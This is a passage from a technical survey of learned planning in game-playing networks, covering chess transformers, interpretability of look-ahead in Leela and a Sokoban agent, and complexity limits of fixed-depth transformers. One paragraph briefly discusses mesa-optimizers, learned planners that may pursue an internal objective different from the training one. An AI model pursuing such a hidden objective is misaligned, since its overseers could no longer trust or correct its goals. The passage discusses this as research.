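The second failure comes from the labels. When Stockfish finds a forced checkmate, it reports the number of moves to mate. The researchers converted all of these values to 100%, so a mate in three and a mate in fifteen have the same label. The top bin also includes other positions with an advantage of more than about 13 pawns. In one game, the 9M network could have forced mate in three moves but played a check that led to mate in five, which still wins if the network follows it up correctly. But each extra move is another chance to blunder or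 drift into a draw, because the network keeps no plan from one move to the next and may switch to a different winning line each time.

The labels give the value of a position if Stockfish plays the rest of the game, so a mate in five is worth the same as a mate in three. That is correct for a perfect player but wrong for the network, which may blunder before it gives mate. One remedy would be to discount later wins. With a factor of 0.99 per move, a mate in three would be worth 97.0% and a mate in five 95.1%, which fall in different bins.

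Ruoss and colleagues used a different workaround. If the network scored all of its top five moves above 99%, the program checked this with Stockfish and then played whichever of the five Stockfish rated highest. The program therefore relied on a search engine to finish some of its won games.

### Chessformer

Ruoss and colleagues suggested that closing the rest of the gap might take a better architecture instead of a larger network. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence for this. Its transformer treats each of the 64 squares as a separate input. In an ordinary transformer, attention determines how much each input affects the others. Chessformer adds an adjustment that depends on the chess position, so the network can, for example, connect squares that are a rook's move apart. In a test with 4-million-parameter networks, the one with this adjustment was rated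 83 points higher than one with a standard way of encoding location, and used about the same computation.

The full network has 191 million parameters and learned from games that an earlier Leela network played with a search of 600 nodes per move. On the ChessBench tournament's rating scale, it scored 2374 with a single forward pass, compared with 2299 for the 270M transformer. It also used about 1/56 as much computation per move as that transformer. Trying every legal move and comparing values raised its rating to 2466.

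Monroe and colleagues also tested the network inside Leela's search. Without search, it was 278 points stronger than a convolutional network that Leela had used in tournaments. With search, it led by 105 to 112 points. Search seems to make up for some of a weaker network's errors, but draws may also have narrowed the gap, since about half of the games were drawn.

Leela and Stockfish both use search. Versions of Leela with Chessformer networks beat Stockfish in the final of one major computer tournament and won two others. Stockfish was still ahead on a leading rating list in April 2026, at 3652 to Leela's 3444, according to *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026).

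### Solving more puzzles and playing worse

Miłosz and colleagues further trained a Leela network, a Chessformer, without search, which raised its accuracy on 100,000 puzzles from 93.9% to 94.9%. The highest-rated version gained 17 rating points, with a margin of error of 8. That figure may overstate the gain, because the researchers picked this version from many configurations and trained each only once.

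The version that solved the most puzzles was trained with an entropy bonus, a reward for spreading probability over many moves, but it gained no measurable playing strength. With a much larger bonus, the network still solved 83% of a smaller set of puzzles but lost 933 of 1,000 games against the original.

In a control experiment, Miłosz and colleagues trained the same network directly on puzzle solutions, excluding the test puzzles. Its puzzle accuracy rose to 96.8% overall and from 60% to 68% on the hardest puzzles, but its playing rating fell by 258 points. In 1,000 games against the original network, it won 169 and lost 730. The researchers attribute the weaker play to the change in training positions. Every puzzle contains a strong tactical move, but most game positions don't, so the network may have learned to play for combinations that weren't there.

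The original network was also much weaker on longer forced mates. It solved 99.9% of mates in one, 92.6% of mates in three, 77.2% of mates in four and 58.0% of mates in five. Longer mates require more correct moves, which explains only part of the decline. If errors were independent, accuracy per move would still fall from about 97% for mates in three to about 90% for mates in five.

Further training mostly corrected errors where the original network had come close to choosing the right move. It corrected about 41% of the errors where the original network had given the right move a probability above 30%, but none of the 390 where that probability was below 5%. A network that learns from its own games can't learn that a move is good unless it sometimes plays that move.

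In some of these cases, the network already contained the information needed to find the right move. In one puzzle, the value head scored a winning queen sacrifice at 100% and every alternative at 62% or less, while the policy head ranked the sacrifice third. Trying each move and choosing the one with the highest value would have found the sacrifice.

### Exchanging training for search

A designer can strengthen a program by training its network for longer or by letting it search more during play. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured how well one substitutes for the other in Hex. Jones trained about 200 AlphaZero-style networks of different sizes on boards from 3×3 to 9×9, using 64 search nodes per move, and saved copies at many points in training. On the 9×9 board, Jones then varied the search during play from 1 to 512 nodes.

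Ten times as much computation in training replaced about 15 times as much during play, down to a search of a single node. If $C_{\text{train}}$ is the computation for training and $C_{\text{play}}$ the computation for each move, programs of equal strength lie roughly along the curve

$$C_{\text{play}} \propto C_{\text{train}}^{-1.18},$$

because $\log_{10} 15 \approx 1.18$. At this rate, replacing a 64-node search with a single evaluation by a network of the same size would take about 34 times as much training.

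The curve also implies a most efficient split between training and search. A program that will make $n$ moves uses $C_{\text{train}} + nC_{\text{play}}$ computation in total, which is smallest when $C_{\text{train}} = 1.18\,nC_{\text{play}}$, so that training takes about 54% of the total. The more moves the program will make, the more training and the less search per move it should use, until the search shrinks to a single node.

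Jones had thought that playing takes much less computation than training, and was surprised that computation in one could so easily replace computation in the other. Jones's later explanation was that search only has to find a good move for the current position, while training has to improve play across the whole distribution of positions.

Hex on a 9×9 board is a small game, and the best networks matched a perfect player, so the rate may not carry over to chess. *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022) later found similar patterns for training in Connect Four and Pentago. It covers more than 2,000 agents and reports that strength grows with network size and computation at nearly identical exponents in the two games. *CHSM8* gives an example from chess of better training standing in for search. A network called ChessLFM gained about 310 points from its own search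 but took 30 times as long per move, and two networks trained on complete games still beat it using one forward pass per move.

In language models, the rate at which training can replace computation when answering depends on the kind of training. On a test of graduate-level science questions, MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* found that a model trained with a tenth of the computation had to generate about 14 times as much text to reach the same score, close to Jones's figure. Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* estimates that matching a hundredfold increase in computation when answering typically takes 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning, whereas at Jones's rate for Hex it would take about 50 times as much training.

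## What a game-playing network computes in one pass

A network that plays without a search program may still do some searching internally. It could instead rate each move by the patterns on the current board, using many heuristics such as recognizing a knight fork. Researchers have examined the internals of Leela's chess network and a family of agents that play the puzzle game Sokoban. Both contain representations of future moves that affect what the network does. But in thousands of chess puzzles, Leela's network computes the right move partway through the pass and then outputs a different one.

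### Three tests for look-ahead in Leela

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies a 15-layer version of Leela's policy network. The network keeps a separate set of activations for each of the 64 squares, and it scores a move using only the final activations at the squares where the piece starts and lands. Jenner and colleagues guessed that it might also store information about future moves on those moves' squares. They kept about 22,500 of 900,000 Lichess puzzles, selecting ones that the network solves and a weaker network doesn't, since easy positions may not require look-ahead. In one puzzle, White puts a knight on g6, Black has to capture it, and White checkmates by moving a rook to h4, which is the third half-move.

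Their first method was activation patching. They made a slightly altered copy of each position, for example by adding or removing a piece, and chose alterations that changed the network's preferred move but had little effect on the weaker network. Then they ran the network on the original position, but replaced its activations at one square in one layer with those from the altered copy. If this lowers the right move's probability $p$, the network was using what it had stored there. At layer 10, patching the third move's landing square lowered the log odds of the right move, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, by 1.88 on average, enough to take a move's probability from 50% to 13%. Apart from the altered square and the first move's landing square, patching the most influential other square in each puzzle lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average.

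Jenner and colleagues also disabled parts of attention heads, the components that move information between squares. One head in layer 12 mattered far more than the other 359. It often carries information from the third move's landing square back to the first move's, which a player needs to choose the first move based on the third. Setting the attention weight between those two squares to zero lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. A drop of 1.5 would reduce a probability of 50% to 18%. Zeroing the head's other 4,095 weights together had a much smaller effect.

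Other heads follow the moves of one type of piece, so a "rook head" links squares that are a rook's move apart. If the third move puts a rook on h4, these heads could compute what the rook would attack from there. Blocking the information that the matching piece's heads carry out of the landing square lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles with longer solutions. Blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect. This result is the hardest to explain as pattern recognition, because the piece hasn't reached that square yet.

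Finally, they trained a probe, a small classifier that reads information from a network's activations. Given the first move's landing square, the probe predicted the third move's landing square with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on a network with random parameters. A probe can show only that the information is present, but the patching and ablation results show that the network uses it.

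All of this concerns a single line of play, and Jenner and colleagues did not test whether the network compares several lines, which they would call search. They also picked positions where look-ahead was especially likely, and their results were weaker in puzzles where the opponent's reply landed on a different square from the first move. So the network looks ahead in some sharp positions, but how much it does so in ordinary ones is unknown.

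### Plans inside a Sokoban agent

Evidence for something closer to search comes from Sokoban, a game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets in a small maze. Boxes can't be pulled, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. In 2019, Guez and colleagues introduced the agent DRC (Deep Repeated ConvLSTM), which learns by trial and error with no explicit model of the game. Unlike Leela's network, DRC is recurrent. It runs its three layers three times before each action and carries its activations over to the next step.

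In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) count an agent as planning if it forms sequences of possible future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets them influence what it does. They trained probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the agent would next step onto the square and the direction in which it would next push a box off the square. The probes did far better on the agent's activations than on the raw board. When drawn as arrows on the board, the probes' predictions form connected paths from boxes to targets. In one level, the agent starts with an obvious route, finds it blocked and replaces it with a longer one. Changing the agent's internal representations of these directions steered it into carrying out different plans.

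In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) worked out much of the mechanism in a similar agent. Its activations form 96 grids, called channels, that line up with the board. For instance, high activation on a square of a "right" channel means a box that reaches it will go right. Learned weights extend these paths one square at a time, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. Obstacles produce negative activation, which spreads back along a path and erases its last few steps so that an alternative can grow. Where paths conflict, the one with the stronger activation suppresses the other. Erasing the memory of the 59 channels that hold paths lowered the solve rate by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37.

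This mechanism helps explain why the agent benefits from extra time, since a path that grows square by square needs more repetitions to cover a longer route. When Guez and colleagues showed the agent the opening position ten times before letting it move, its solve rate rose by 4.7%. An earlier study by Taufeeque and colleagues found that the agent often pauses for a few steps before acting, and that its plan changes faster during those pauses. Bush and colleagues report that the agent began to benefit from extra computation at the same time in training as its plans appeared. Leela's network can't pause this way because its 15 layers limit how many steps it can do in sequence.

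Some AI safety researchers also worry that a model that learns to plan could pursue a different objective from the one used in training. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) introduced the term mesa-optimizer for a trained model that itself searches among possibilities for one that scores highly on an objective represented inside it. The Sokoban agent fits the searching half of this definition fairly well. Leela's network fits it less well, because the evidence so far shows only that it looks ahead along one line of play, not that it chooses among several. Jenner and colleagues still suggest using networks like it to study the risk in a toy setting.

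### Solutions that the final layer overrides

*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) shows that even when a network has learned to look ahead, it often doesn't play the move its look-ahead supports. The researchers studied the same Leela network using the logit lens, which reads out the move probabilities the network would give if all layers after a certain point contributed nothing. This gives a separate policy for each layer. The policies improve with depth, but they plateau for a long stretch in the middle and then improve sharply in the last few layers.

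In many puzzles, an intermediate layer ranked the correct move first and the final layer did not. Sandmann and colleagues call these "forgotten puzzles." They collected 8,648 of them using filters like those of Jenner and colleagues. To ensure that the full network could finish the combination, they also required it to assign more than 50% probability to each of the player's later moves once the earlier moves had been played. The same filters produced 23,601 puzzles that the network solved.

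About 87% of the puzzles with overridden solutions involve a sacrifice, and more than three quarters of the correct moves give check. The network plays a quiet move instead in 68.3% of cases. Nearly half of these puzzles end in checkmate, about half of those within two moves.

Sandmann and colleagues repeated all three earlier tests to check whether look-ahead fails in these positions and the middle layers find the right move by luck. The third move's landing square was again unusually important, and a probe could still predict it with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on solved puzzles. They then took the puzzles where patching had detected look-ahead and the second-to-last layer still ranked the solution first. Cutting the one attention weight that carries information back from the third move removed the solution from first place in 29.9% of them, compared with 9.8% when they cut all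 the head's other weights. Also cutting the matching weight in a second head, one of several that *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) identifies, raised the figure to 44.4%. Look-ahead therefore works in these puzzles and supports at least a good share of the solutions. In 63.4% of the forgotten puzzles, the solution still ranked first after the last attention step, so only the final feed-forward step could have removed it.

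### One position, layer by layer

In one forgotten puzzle, Black can capture on f1 with the queen, giving check, and mate on the next move. Every other move leaves Black more than four pawns behind. The table tracks three candidate moves through the network: the winning capture, a queen capture on h2 that also gives check, and a queen retreat to c8.

| Policy read after | Capture on f1 (wins) | Capture on h2 | Retreat to c8 |
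|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| Layer 0 | 45.7% | 23.8% | under 0.1% |
| Layer 5 | 66.5% | 23.6% | under 0.1% |
| Layer 11 | 60.3% | 23.3% | 0.1% |
| Layer 12 | 88.3% | 3.3% | 0.1% |
| Layer 13 | 30.6% | 3.1% | 2.4% |
| Final output | 5.8% | 0.2% | 37.0% |

The early layers probably do little to identify the winning move, since they favor captures in general and the losing capture on h2 stays in second place through most of the network. The two captures separate at layer 12, which contains the head that carries information back from the third move. This is consistent with look-ahead distinguishing them, and zeroing that head's key weight cuts the winning move's final probability from 5.8% to 1.0%. At layer 13 the winning move is weaker but still first. The final layer then ranks the retreat first, followed by two other quiet moves.

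### The value head rates the solution higher

In the position above, the value head gives Black a 99.8% chance of winning after the capture on f1 and a 0.3% chance after the retreat that the policy ranks first. In 97.0% of the forgotten puzzles, it gives a higher win probability after the solution than after the policy's choice.

An agent that maximized the value head's estimates would have captured on f1. One could invent a utility function that the policy's choice maximizes, such as one that penalizes sacrifices, but the value head does not estimate that utility. Therefore, no single utility function describes both outputs as coming from one maximizer.

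The two heads don't contradict each other about the same input, though. The 97.0% figure compares positions after a move has been made. At the puzzle position itself the value head misses the win too, giving it an average probability of 21.6%, which rises to 75.6% once the solution is on the board. This makes sense if the value head predicts how the network will actually play. Write $s_a$ for the position after move $a$, with all values from the point of view of the player choosing. For a player who always picks the best move,

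$$V(s) = \max_a V(s_a),$$

whereas for a player who follows a policy $\pi$,

$$V^\pi(s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\,V^\pi(s_a).$$

Sandmann and colleagues computed the right-hand side of the second equation from the network's own outputs and got an average win probability of 23.0%, close to the 21.6% that the value head gives directly. Under the first equation, the average would be at least 75.6%. So on average, the value head is a fairly accurate forecast for a player that doesn't maximize. The match is looser in individual positions. In the example above, the weighted average is about 6% and the direct estimate is 1.4%, though both are far below 99.8%.

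### Is the preference for safe moves a mistake?

Sandmann and colleagues blame a learned preference for safe play. To measure it, they took hand-written terms from an old version of Stockfish, such as the safety of one's own king, and calculated how much each layer's policy would change them on average:

$$\Delta c_\ell = \sum_m \pi_\ell(m)\,\big[c(s_m) - c(s)\big],$$

where $c$ is the term and $\pi_\ell$ is the policy read out at layer $\ell$. Later layers put more weight on protecting their own king and reducing the opponent's threats, and less on making threats.

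They then steered the network by adding a fixed vector to its activations at layer 13. They derived the vector from ordinary games between chess programs, not from puzzles, and it shifts the output toward giving less weight to the opponent's threats. Steering recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the steered network solved 519 that it had previously missed and missed 129 that it had previously solved. Random vectors had much smaller effects.

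This is good evidence that a preference for safety contributes to the override. But steering also solved 34.4% of the general puzzles that no layer had solved before, so it does more than remove an override. Puzzle solutions often involve sacrifices, so almost any push toward aggression should help. Sandmann and colleagues checked whether their safety terms were merely markers for captures, checks and sacrifices, and found that this explained only part of the effect.

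The network's caution about sacrifices may help it on average, because most sacrifices in real games are bad moves and it has only one pass to choose a move. The final layer clearly improves play, since the policy at layer 13 is about 600 rating points weaker than the full network. Miłosz and colleagues found that making a network better at puzzles can make it worse at chess.

This reply explains why the preference exists, but it doesn't make the overrides correct. Sandmann and colleagues ran the search that generates Leela's training targets on each forgotten puzzle. On average, the search put 93.1% of its visits on the solution, and it visited the solution most in 99.4% of puzzles. In 77.5% of the puzzles, layer 13 had a lower policy training loss against this target than the final output did. These positions most likely never came up in training. If they had, the loss would have pushed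 the network toward the solution.

The teacher was right and the network had computed the answer at an earlier layer, so of the three parts of the amortization gap, generalization is probably the main source of the error. But fixing these positions might still use up capacity that the network needs elsewhere.

A small search recovers most of the forgotten solutions. Leela plays the solution in 53.7% of the forgotten puzzles with a budget of eight nodes, and in 97.8% with 800. If the search takes its priors from layer 13 instead of the final layer, Leela solves 75.3% with eight nodes. The final layer's priors direct the first visits to quiet moves, and the search must use nodes to establish that those moves lose.

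## What a fixed-depth network cannot compute

A 15-layer network does the same 15 rounds of computation on every position, easy or hard, while a search can run longer. Training can improve those rounds but can't add more. Complexity theory gives good reason to think that for some decision problems, no fixed number of rounds is enough. The resulting loss belongs to the representation part of the amortization gap.

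### Steps that have to happen in order

Take a short list of instructions:

$$x_1 = 1,\quad x_2 = 0,\quad x_3 = x_1 \text{ and } x_2,\quad x_4 = \text{not } x_3,\quad x_5 = x_1 \text{ and } x_4,\quad x_6 = \text{not } x_5.$$

Working down the list gives $x_3 = 0$, $x_4 = 1$, $x_5 = 1$ and $x_6 = 0$. Each line uses an earlier result, so finding the last value requires finding the others first. Finding the last value in a list like this is called the circuit value problem. Nobody knows a general way to finish a long list much faster by dividing it among many workers.

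Other tasks look serial but can be done largely in parallel. To find where a token ends up after a thousand moves to the left or right, you can count the moves in each direction, in any order. Or suppose each of many boxes contains the number of the next box to open, and the task is to find the box 1,024 steps later. A team can work out where two steps lead from every box, then use those answers to work out four steps, then eight, and finish in ten rounds instead of 1,024. But the number of rounds still grows with the length of the chain, and a network with a fixed number of layers can't add rounds.

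### From transformers to threshold circuits

The formal version of this idea is a circuit, a network of gates that each read some bits and output one bit. The circuit's size is its number of gates, and its depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output, which is the number of steps that must happen in order. Each circuit handles inputs of one length $n$, so theorists study families with one circuit per length and ask how size and depth grow with $n$.

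The class AC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of constant depth and polynomial size can solve with "and", "or" and "not" gates. (Polynomial size means that the number of gates grows no faster than some fixed power of the input length $n$, such as $n^3$.) TC⁰ also allows majority gates, which output 1 if more than half of their inputs are 1. No AC⁰ circuit family can compute a majority, so TC⁰ contains problems that AC⁰ does not.

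Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve only problems in TC⁰ if its internal numbers have on the order of $\log n$ bits for an input of $n$ tokens. This condition is realistic, since pointing to one of 2,048 input tokens takes 11 bits and networks typically store numbers in 16 or 32. *Transformers in Uniform TC0* (2024) extends the bound to far higher precision than is usable in practice.

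Proofs of this kind replace each part of the network with a small circuit, as Kolaitis and Sengupta explain in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026). The hardest part to replace is attention, which averages up to $n$ numbers, but majority gates can do that in constant depth. Stacking a fixed number of such layers still gives constant depth.

Merrill and Sabharwal suggest that this limit comes from the parallelism that makes transformers practical to train. A transformer processes all its inputs at once, which suits modern hardware, and they expect any equally parallel design to have similar limits.

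### How hard optimal decisions are

Four larger classes describe the difficulty of decision-making. P contains the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. NP contains those where it can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. PSPACE allows any amount of time but only a polynomial amount of memory, and EXPTIME allows exponential time. Each class contains the one before it:

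$$\mathsf{TC^0} \subseteq \mathsf{P} \subseteq \mathsf{NP} \subseteq \mathsf{PSPACE} \subseteq \mathsf{EXPTIME}.$$

A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and a simple procedure can translate every other problem in the class into it. A shortcut for one complete problem would therefore give a shortcut for every problem in the class.

The easiest case is a Markov decision process small enough to write out as a table of states, actions, rewards and probabilities. The standard exact method starts at the horizon and works backward. If $V_h(s)$ is the best expected return from state $s$ at step $h$, then

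$$V_h(s) = \max_a \Big[\, r(s,a) + \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V_{h+1}(s') \Big].$$

Backward induction finds the best policy for a Markov decision process by working back from the last step. With 1,000 states, 10 actions and 100 steps, it takes about a billion multiplications, which is little work for a computer. But it must run in 100 successive rounds, because each round depends on the results of the one before. Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis proved in 1987 that finding the best policy is P-complete.

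They also showed that the problem is much easier to parallelize when each action has only one possible outcome. The trick with the boxes then works, because one can find the best two-step route between every pair of states, then the best four-step route, and so on. The trick fails when outcomes are random, because the best second action depends on where the first one led, so no single route covers both steps.

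If TC⁰ differs from P, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can compute the optimal return for every such table. Choosing the optimal action can be just as hard. If the agent can take a fixed payment at the start instead of playing, choosing correctly requires determining whether the optimal return exceeds the payment.

Most interesting problems are too large to write out as a table. Classical planning describes a world by conditions that are true or false, and each action by the conditions it requires and changes. The problem is to decide whether any sequence of actions reaches the goal. Twenty conditions allow about a million states, and plans can be correspondingly long. The Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, for example, takes 1,048,575 moves. Tom Bylander proved in 1991 that classical planning is PSPACE-complete.

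Chess on an $n$-by-$n$ board is harder still. Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved in 1981 that deciding who wins from a given position is EXPTIME-complete. Their version has no rule that ends a game after a set number of moves without a capture or pawn move. If it had one, and that number grew only polynomially with $n$, the problem would be in PSPACE.

### Representing the rules, the policy and the value

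Even if one forward pass can't compute the best action, it may be able to compute what each action leads to, and search could then use the network as its model of the environment. In *Rethinking Model-based, Policy-based, and Value-based Reinforcement Learning*, Feng and Zhong (2023) constructed decision problems that show how much harder it can be to compute the best action than to predict what an action leads to.

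In one decision problem, the agent receives a logical formula with $n$ variables and $n$ clauses, such as "$u_1$ or not $u_2$ or $u_3$". It can give up at once for a reward of 0.5. Otherwise it sets the variables one at a time and earns 1 if every clause is true and 0 otherwise. The rules are in AC⁰, since each action changes one bit and the final check takes a layer of "or" gates and one "and" gate. But the agent should try only if some setting satisfies the formula, and deciding whether one does is the NP-complete problem 3-SAT. Both the optimal policy and the optimal value are therefore NP-complete to compute.

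In the other problem, the optimal policy is easier to compute than its value. The agent receives a list like the one with $x_1$ to $x_6$, but with every value blank. Each action fills in one line, and the agent earns a reward if the last line comes out as 1. It can act optimally by filling in any blank line whose inputs are known, and a constant-depth circuit can identify such a line. Predicting the reward requires computing the last value in advance, which is P-complete.

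Feng and Zhong conclude that the model may be the easiest to represent, followed by the policy and then the value function. The policy is never much harder to represent than the optimal action values, because a network that has those values can find the best action by comparing them. But the model can be harder to represent than both the policy and the value function. In an environment with complicated dynamics and a constant reward, for example, the value function is trivial and every policy is optimal.

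Earlier researchers had compared only some of these. In 2020, Dong and colleagues built examples where a few straight-line pieces describe the model but the optimal value function needs exponentially many. Repeating a simple operation can produce this kind of growth. If you double a number between 0 and 1 and drop the whole part, the graph of the result has two straight pieces, and if you do this ten times in a row, it has 1,024. *On Representation Complexity of Model-based and Model-free Reinforcement Learning* (2023) used circuits and proved that an optimal value function can require computing a majority, which AC⁰ circuits cannot do. Feng and Zhong object that this gap is too small to matter for neural networks, since networks with a constant number of layers can compute majorities.

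A function that is easy to represent may still be hard to learn. In the ChessBench experiments, networks that predicted values played better than a network that predicted the best move, although in theory a policy is easier to represent than a value function.

*What Planning Problems Can a Relational Neural Network Solve?* (Mao, Lozano-Pérez, Tenenbaum and Kaelbling, 2023) examines when a one-pass policy is enough for planning. It covers networks that take in objects and the relations between them, and sorts planning problems into three classes by how the network's width and depth must grow with the number of objects and the length of the plan. The analysis links these networks to a search that works backward from the goal, one subgoal at a time. For example, to get a block from the bottom of a stack, a robot must first clear the blocks above it. The network has to trace the stack upward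 to find them, so taller stacks need more layers. When subgoals interfere with one another, as in Sokoban, the network may have to track many combinations at once.

### Writing down intermediate results

The agent that fills in the list gets around its fixed depth by acting, because each action records a value that its next forward pass can read. A language model can do the same with a chain of thought. It writes a token in one forward pass, adds it to its input and runs again, so a model with $L$ layers that writes $t$ tokens can do about $tL$ layers of computation in series. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) proves that $T$ written steps let a fixed-depth transformer compute the output of any circuit with $T$ gates. For the list above, the model could write 0, 1, 1, 0.

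The benefit of intermediate steps depends on how their number grows with the length of the input. Kolaitis and Sengupta report that a logarithmic number leaves the transformer inside TC⁰. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) finds that a linear number makes transformers more powerful on serial problems, and that with polynomially many steps they can solve exactly the problems in P. The last result assumes a simplified form of attention that averages over the highest-scoring inputs and ignores the rest.

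The proof that a transformer can solve every problem in P has it simulate a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer with a head that moves along a tape, reading and writing symbols. The transformer can't store the tape, so it writes a log of what the machine does at each step. To read the current symbol, it adds up the recorded head movements to find the head's position, looks for the last time the head was there, and copies the symbol the machine wrote then.

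Looped transformers, which run the same layers repeatedly before producing any output, also gain serial steps. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) reviews evidence that they can do whatever a deterministic chain of thought can do in the same number of rounds. With a logarithmic number of rounds, they can do more. A chain of thought adds one token per round, while a loop updates the activations at every position, as the doubling trick with the boxes requires. The Sokoban agent that improved with extra computation time uses this kind of loop.

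Explicit search also adds serial steps, since each simulation in MCTS depends on the results of earlier ones. If the number of simulations grows only polynomially, the search stays within P, so the last column of this table applies to it too.

| Decision problem | Complete for | A fixed-depth transformer fails on some instances if | Polynomially many serial steps fail on some instances if |
|---|---|---|---|
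| Markov decision process written out as a table | P | TC⁰ ≠ P | They suffice |
| Feng and Zhong's formula problem | NP | TC⁰ ≠ NP | P ≠ NP |
| Classical planning | PSPACE | Proved | P ≠ PSPACE |
| Chess on an $n$-by-$n$ board | EXPTIME | Proved | Proved |

The hardness of generalized chess is therefore a poor argument for preferring search to trained networks, because a search with a polynomial budget can't play it perfectly either. The first row is the clearest case for search, because a polynomial number of serial steps is enough there and a constant number probably isn't.

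### Which assumptions are still open

The entries marked "proved" follow from theorems showing that computers with more time or memory can solve strictly more problems. A machine with logarithmic memory can evaluate uniform TC⁰ circuits, which one simple procedure generates for every input length, so uniform TC⁰ can't contain all of PSPACE. This proof may not cover networks trained separately for each board size, because they might have nothing in common. Researchers still don't know whether unrelated threshold circuits of polynomial size could solve every problem in EXPTIME.

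In August 2026, Kolaitis and Sengupta listed whether TC⁰ equals P as an open question. AI models have since settled several famous problems in complexity theory, and the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson describes two related ones in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). In November, models from Anthropic and OpenAI proved that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP for circuits of additions and multiplications. The two companies had also refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that 3-SAT takes time exponential in the number of variables.

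Neither result separates TC⁰ from P. The refutation makes Feng and Zhong's formula problem easier than most theorists expected, but doesn't put it in P. Aaronson lowered his confidence that P ≠ NP from 97% to 95% after the refutation, then raised it to 96% after the proof about VP and VNP. The Computational Complexity blog post *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (December 3, 2026) still treats P versus NP as open and advises readers not to expect AI to settle it soon.

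A proof that P ≠ NP would remove every assumption from the second and third rows of the table, but the assumption in the first row would remain because TC⁰ could still equal P.

### A small transformer that learns to search

Results about what a network can represent show that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them. *Agentic Transformers Provably Learn to Search via Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) proves that training does find them in one simple case. An agent explores a hidden tree in which every node has either $k$ branches or none. At each step it sees which node it is on and whether that node is a dead end, the goal or neither, then moves down a branch or back up. Repeating an action at the same node ends the episode. The agent is rewarded only for reaching the goal.

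A tiny transformer with two attention heads can solve this task by depth-first search, which follows a branch to its end and then backs up to the most recent untried branch. One head looks up the agent's earlier visits to the current node and lowers the scores of branches it has already tried. The other raises the score for going up at a dead end and lowers it elsewhere. Once the agent has tried every branch at a node, going up has the highest score.

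Yang and colleagues proved that reinforcement learning produces this mechanism from the reward alone. When the agent has trained only on trees one level deep, its success rate shrinks by roughly a factor of $k$ with each extra level. After further training on two-level trees, it succeeds almost every time on trees up to any chosen maximum depth $L$. In simulations with three branches per node, an agent trained this way also handled trees of three and four levels.

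The drawback of this generalization is that the proof's bound on the second stage of training grows in proportion to $k^L$. With three branches, raising the maximum depth from four to ten multiplies the bound by 729. The proof also assumes a simplified network and a second stage that trains only some of its weights.

When some branches are more likely than others to contain the goal, the optimal policy for a suitable discount factor tries the more likely branches first, which gives the shortest expected search. In simulations, training with a discount factor of 0.9 found this policy.

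The agent is still subject to the limits on fixed-depth networks. Each forward pass only looks up what has already happened and picks the next move, and the serial part of the search takes place over many moves in the environment. A chess player can't take a move back after exploring it, so it would have to search in a chain of thought or on a simulated board. The search is also slow. A tree with three branches at each node and ten levels has 59,049 endpoints, and if the goal is equally likely to be at any of them, the agent visits about half on average.

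### An ordinary chessboard

These theorems put no limit on how well a network can play on an 8-by-8 board. Merrill and Sabharwal stress that their bounds apply only when the input is large enough, and that a transformer may easily solve the same problems on small inputs. On a fixed board, a circuit a few layers deep could in principle store a table of the best move for every position, with one gate to recognize each position and another layer to read off the move. But Shannon estimated that chess has about $10^{43}$ positions, and the largest ChessBench network has 270 million parameters, far too few to store a move for each. How well a network can play therefore depends on how far the regularities of chess allow it to compress that table, which complexity theory does not establish.

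Experiments with chess networks don't clearly show that limited depth holds them back. When Ruoss and colleagues kept the number of parameters fixed, extra layers helped only up to a point, so a lack of serial steps was probably not the main problem at that size. However, Leela's accuracy drops on longer forced mates, as it would if the network ran out of serial steps, though longer mates may also be rarer in training.

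The theorems are also about the worst case. A problem can be complete for a complexity class because of a few strange instances that encode logic circuits, even if almost all the instances an agent meets are easy.

Most of these results are about exact solutions. Merrill and Sabharwal note that they often extend to approximate ones, but only where theorists have proved that approximation is hard too. An agent that can't find the optimal action may still lose little by choosing another. Suppose that 10% of the formulas in Feng and Zhong's problem have a solution. A perfect agent would earn 0.55 on average, and an agent that always gives up would earn 0.50 without any computation.

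## When adding search helps and when it hurts

Search made the chess networks in Ruoss and colleagues' tournament much stronger. A chess program can calculate the exact result of each move, but a robot has to predict the results of its actions with a learned model, and searching with such a model can make an agent much worse. Chang, Henaff and colleagues (2026), in *The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, added planning to an agent that had learned to make a simulated humanoid stand. Its score fell from 868 to 111 out of a possible 1,000.

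### Too many futures

Search can fail even with a perfect model. Chang and colleagues give the example of a chain of states with $A$ possible actions in each. One action moves the agent a step along the chain, and every other action sends it to a dead end that it can never leave. The only reward is at the far end. Suppose the agent samples $m$ random plans of $n$ actions each, and follows the one with the highest value. Only one of the $A^n$ possible plans stays on the chain, so the probability of sampling it at least once is

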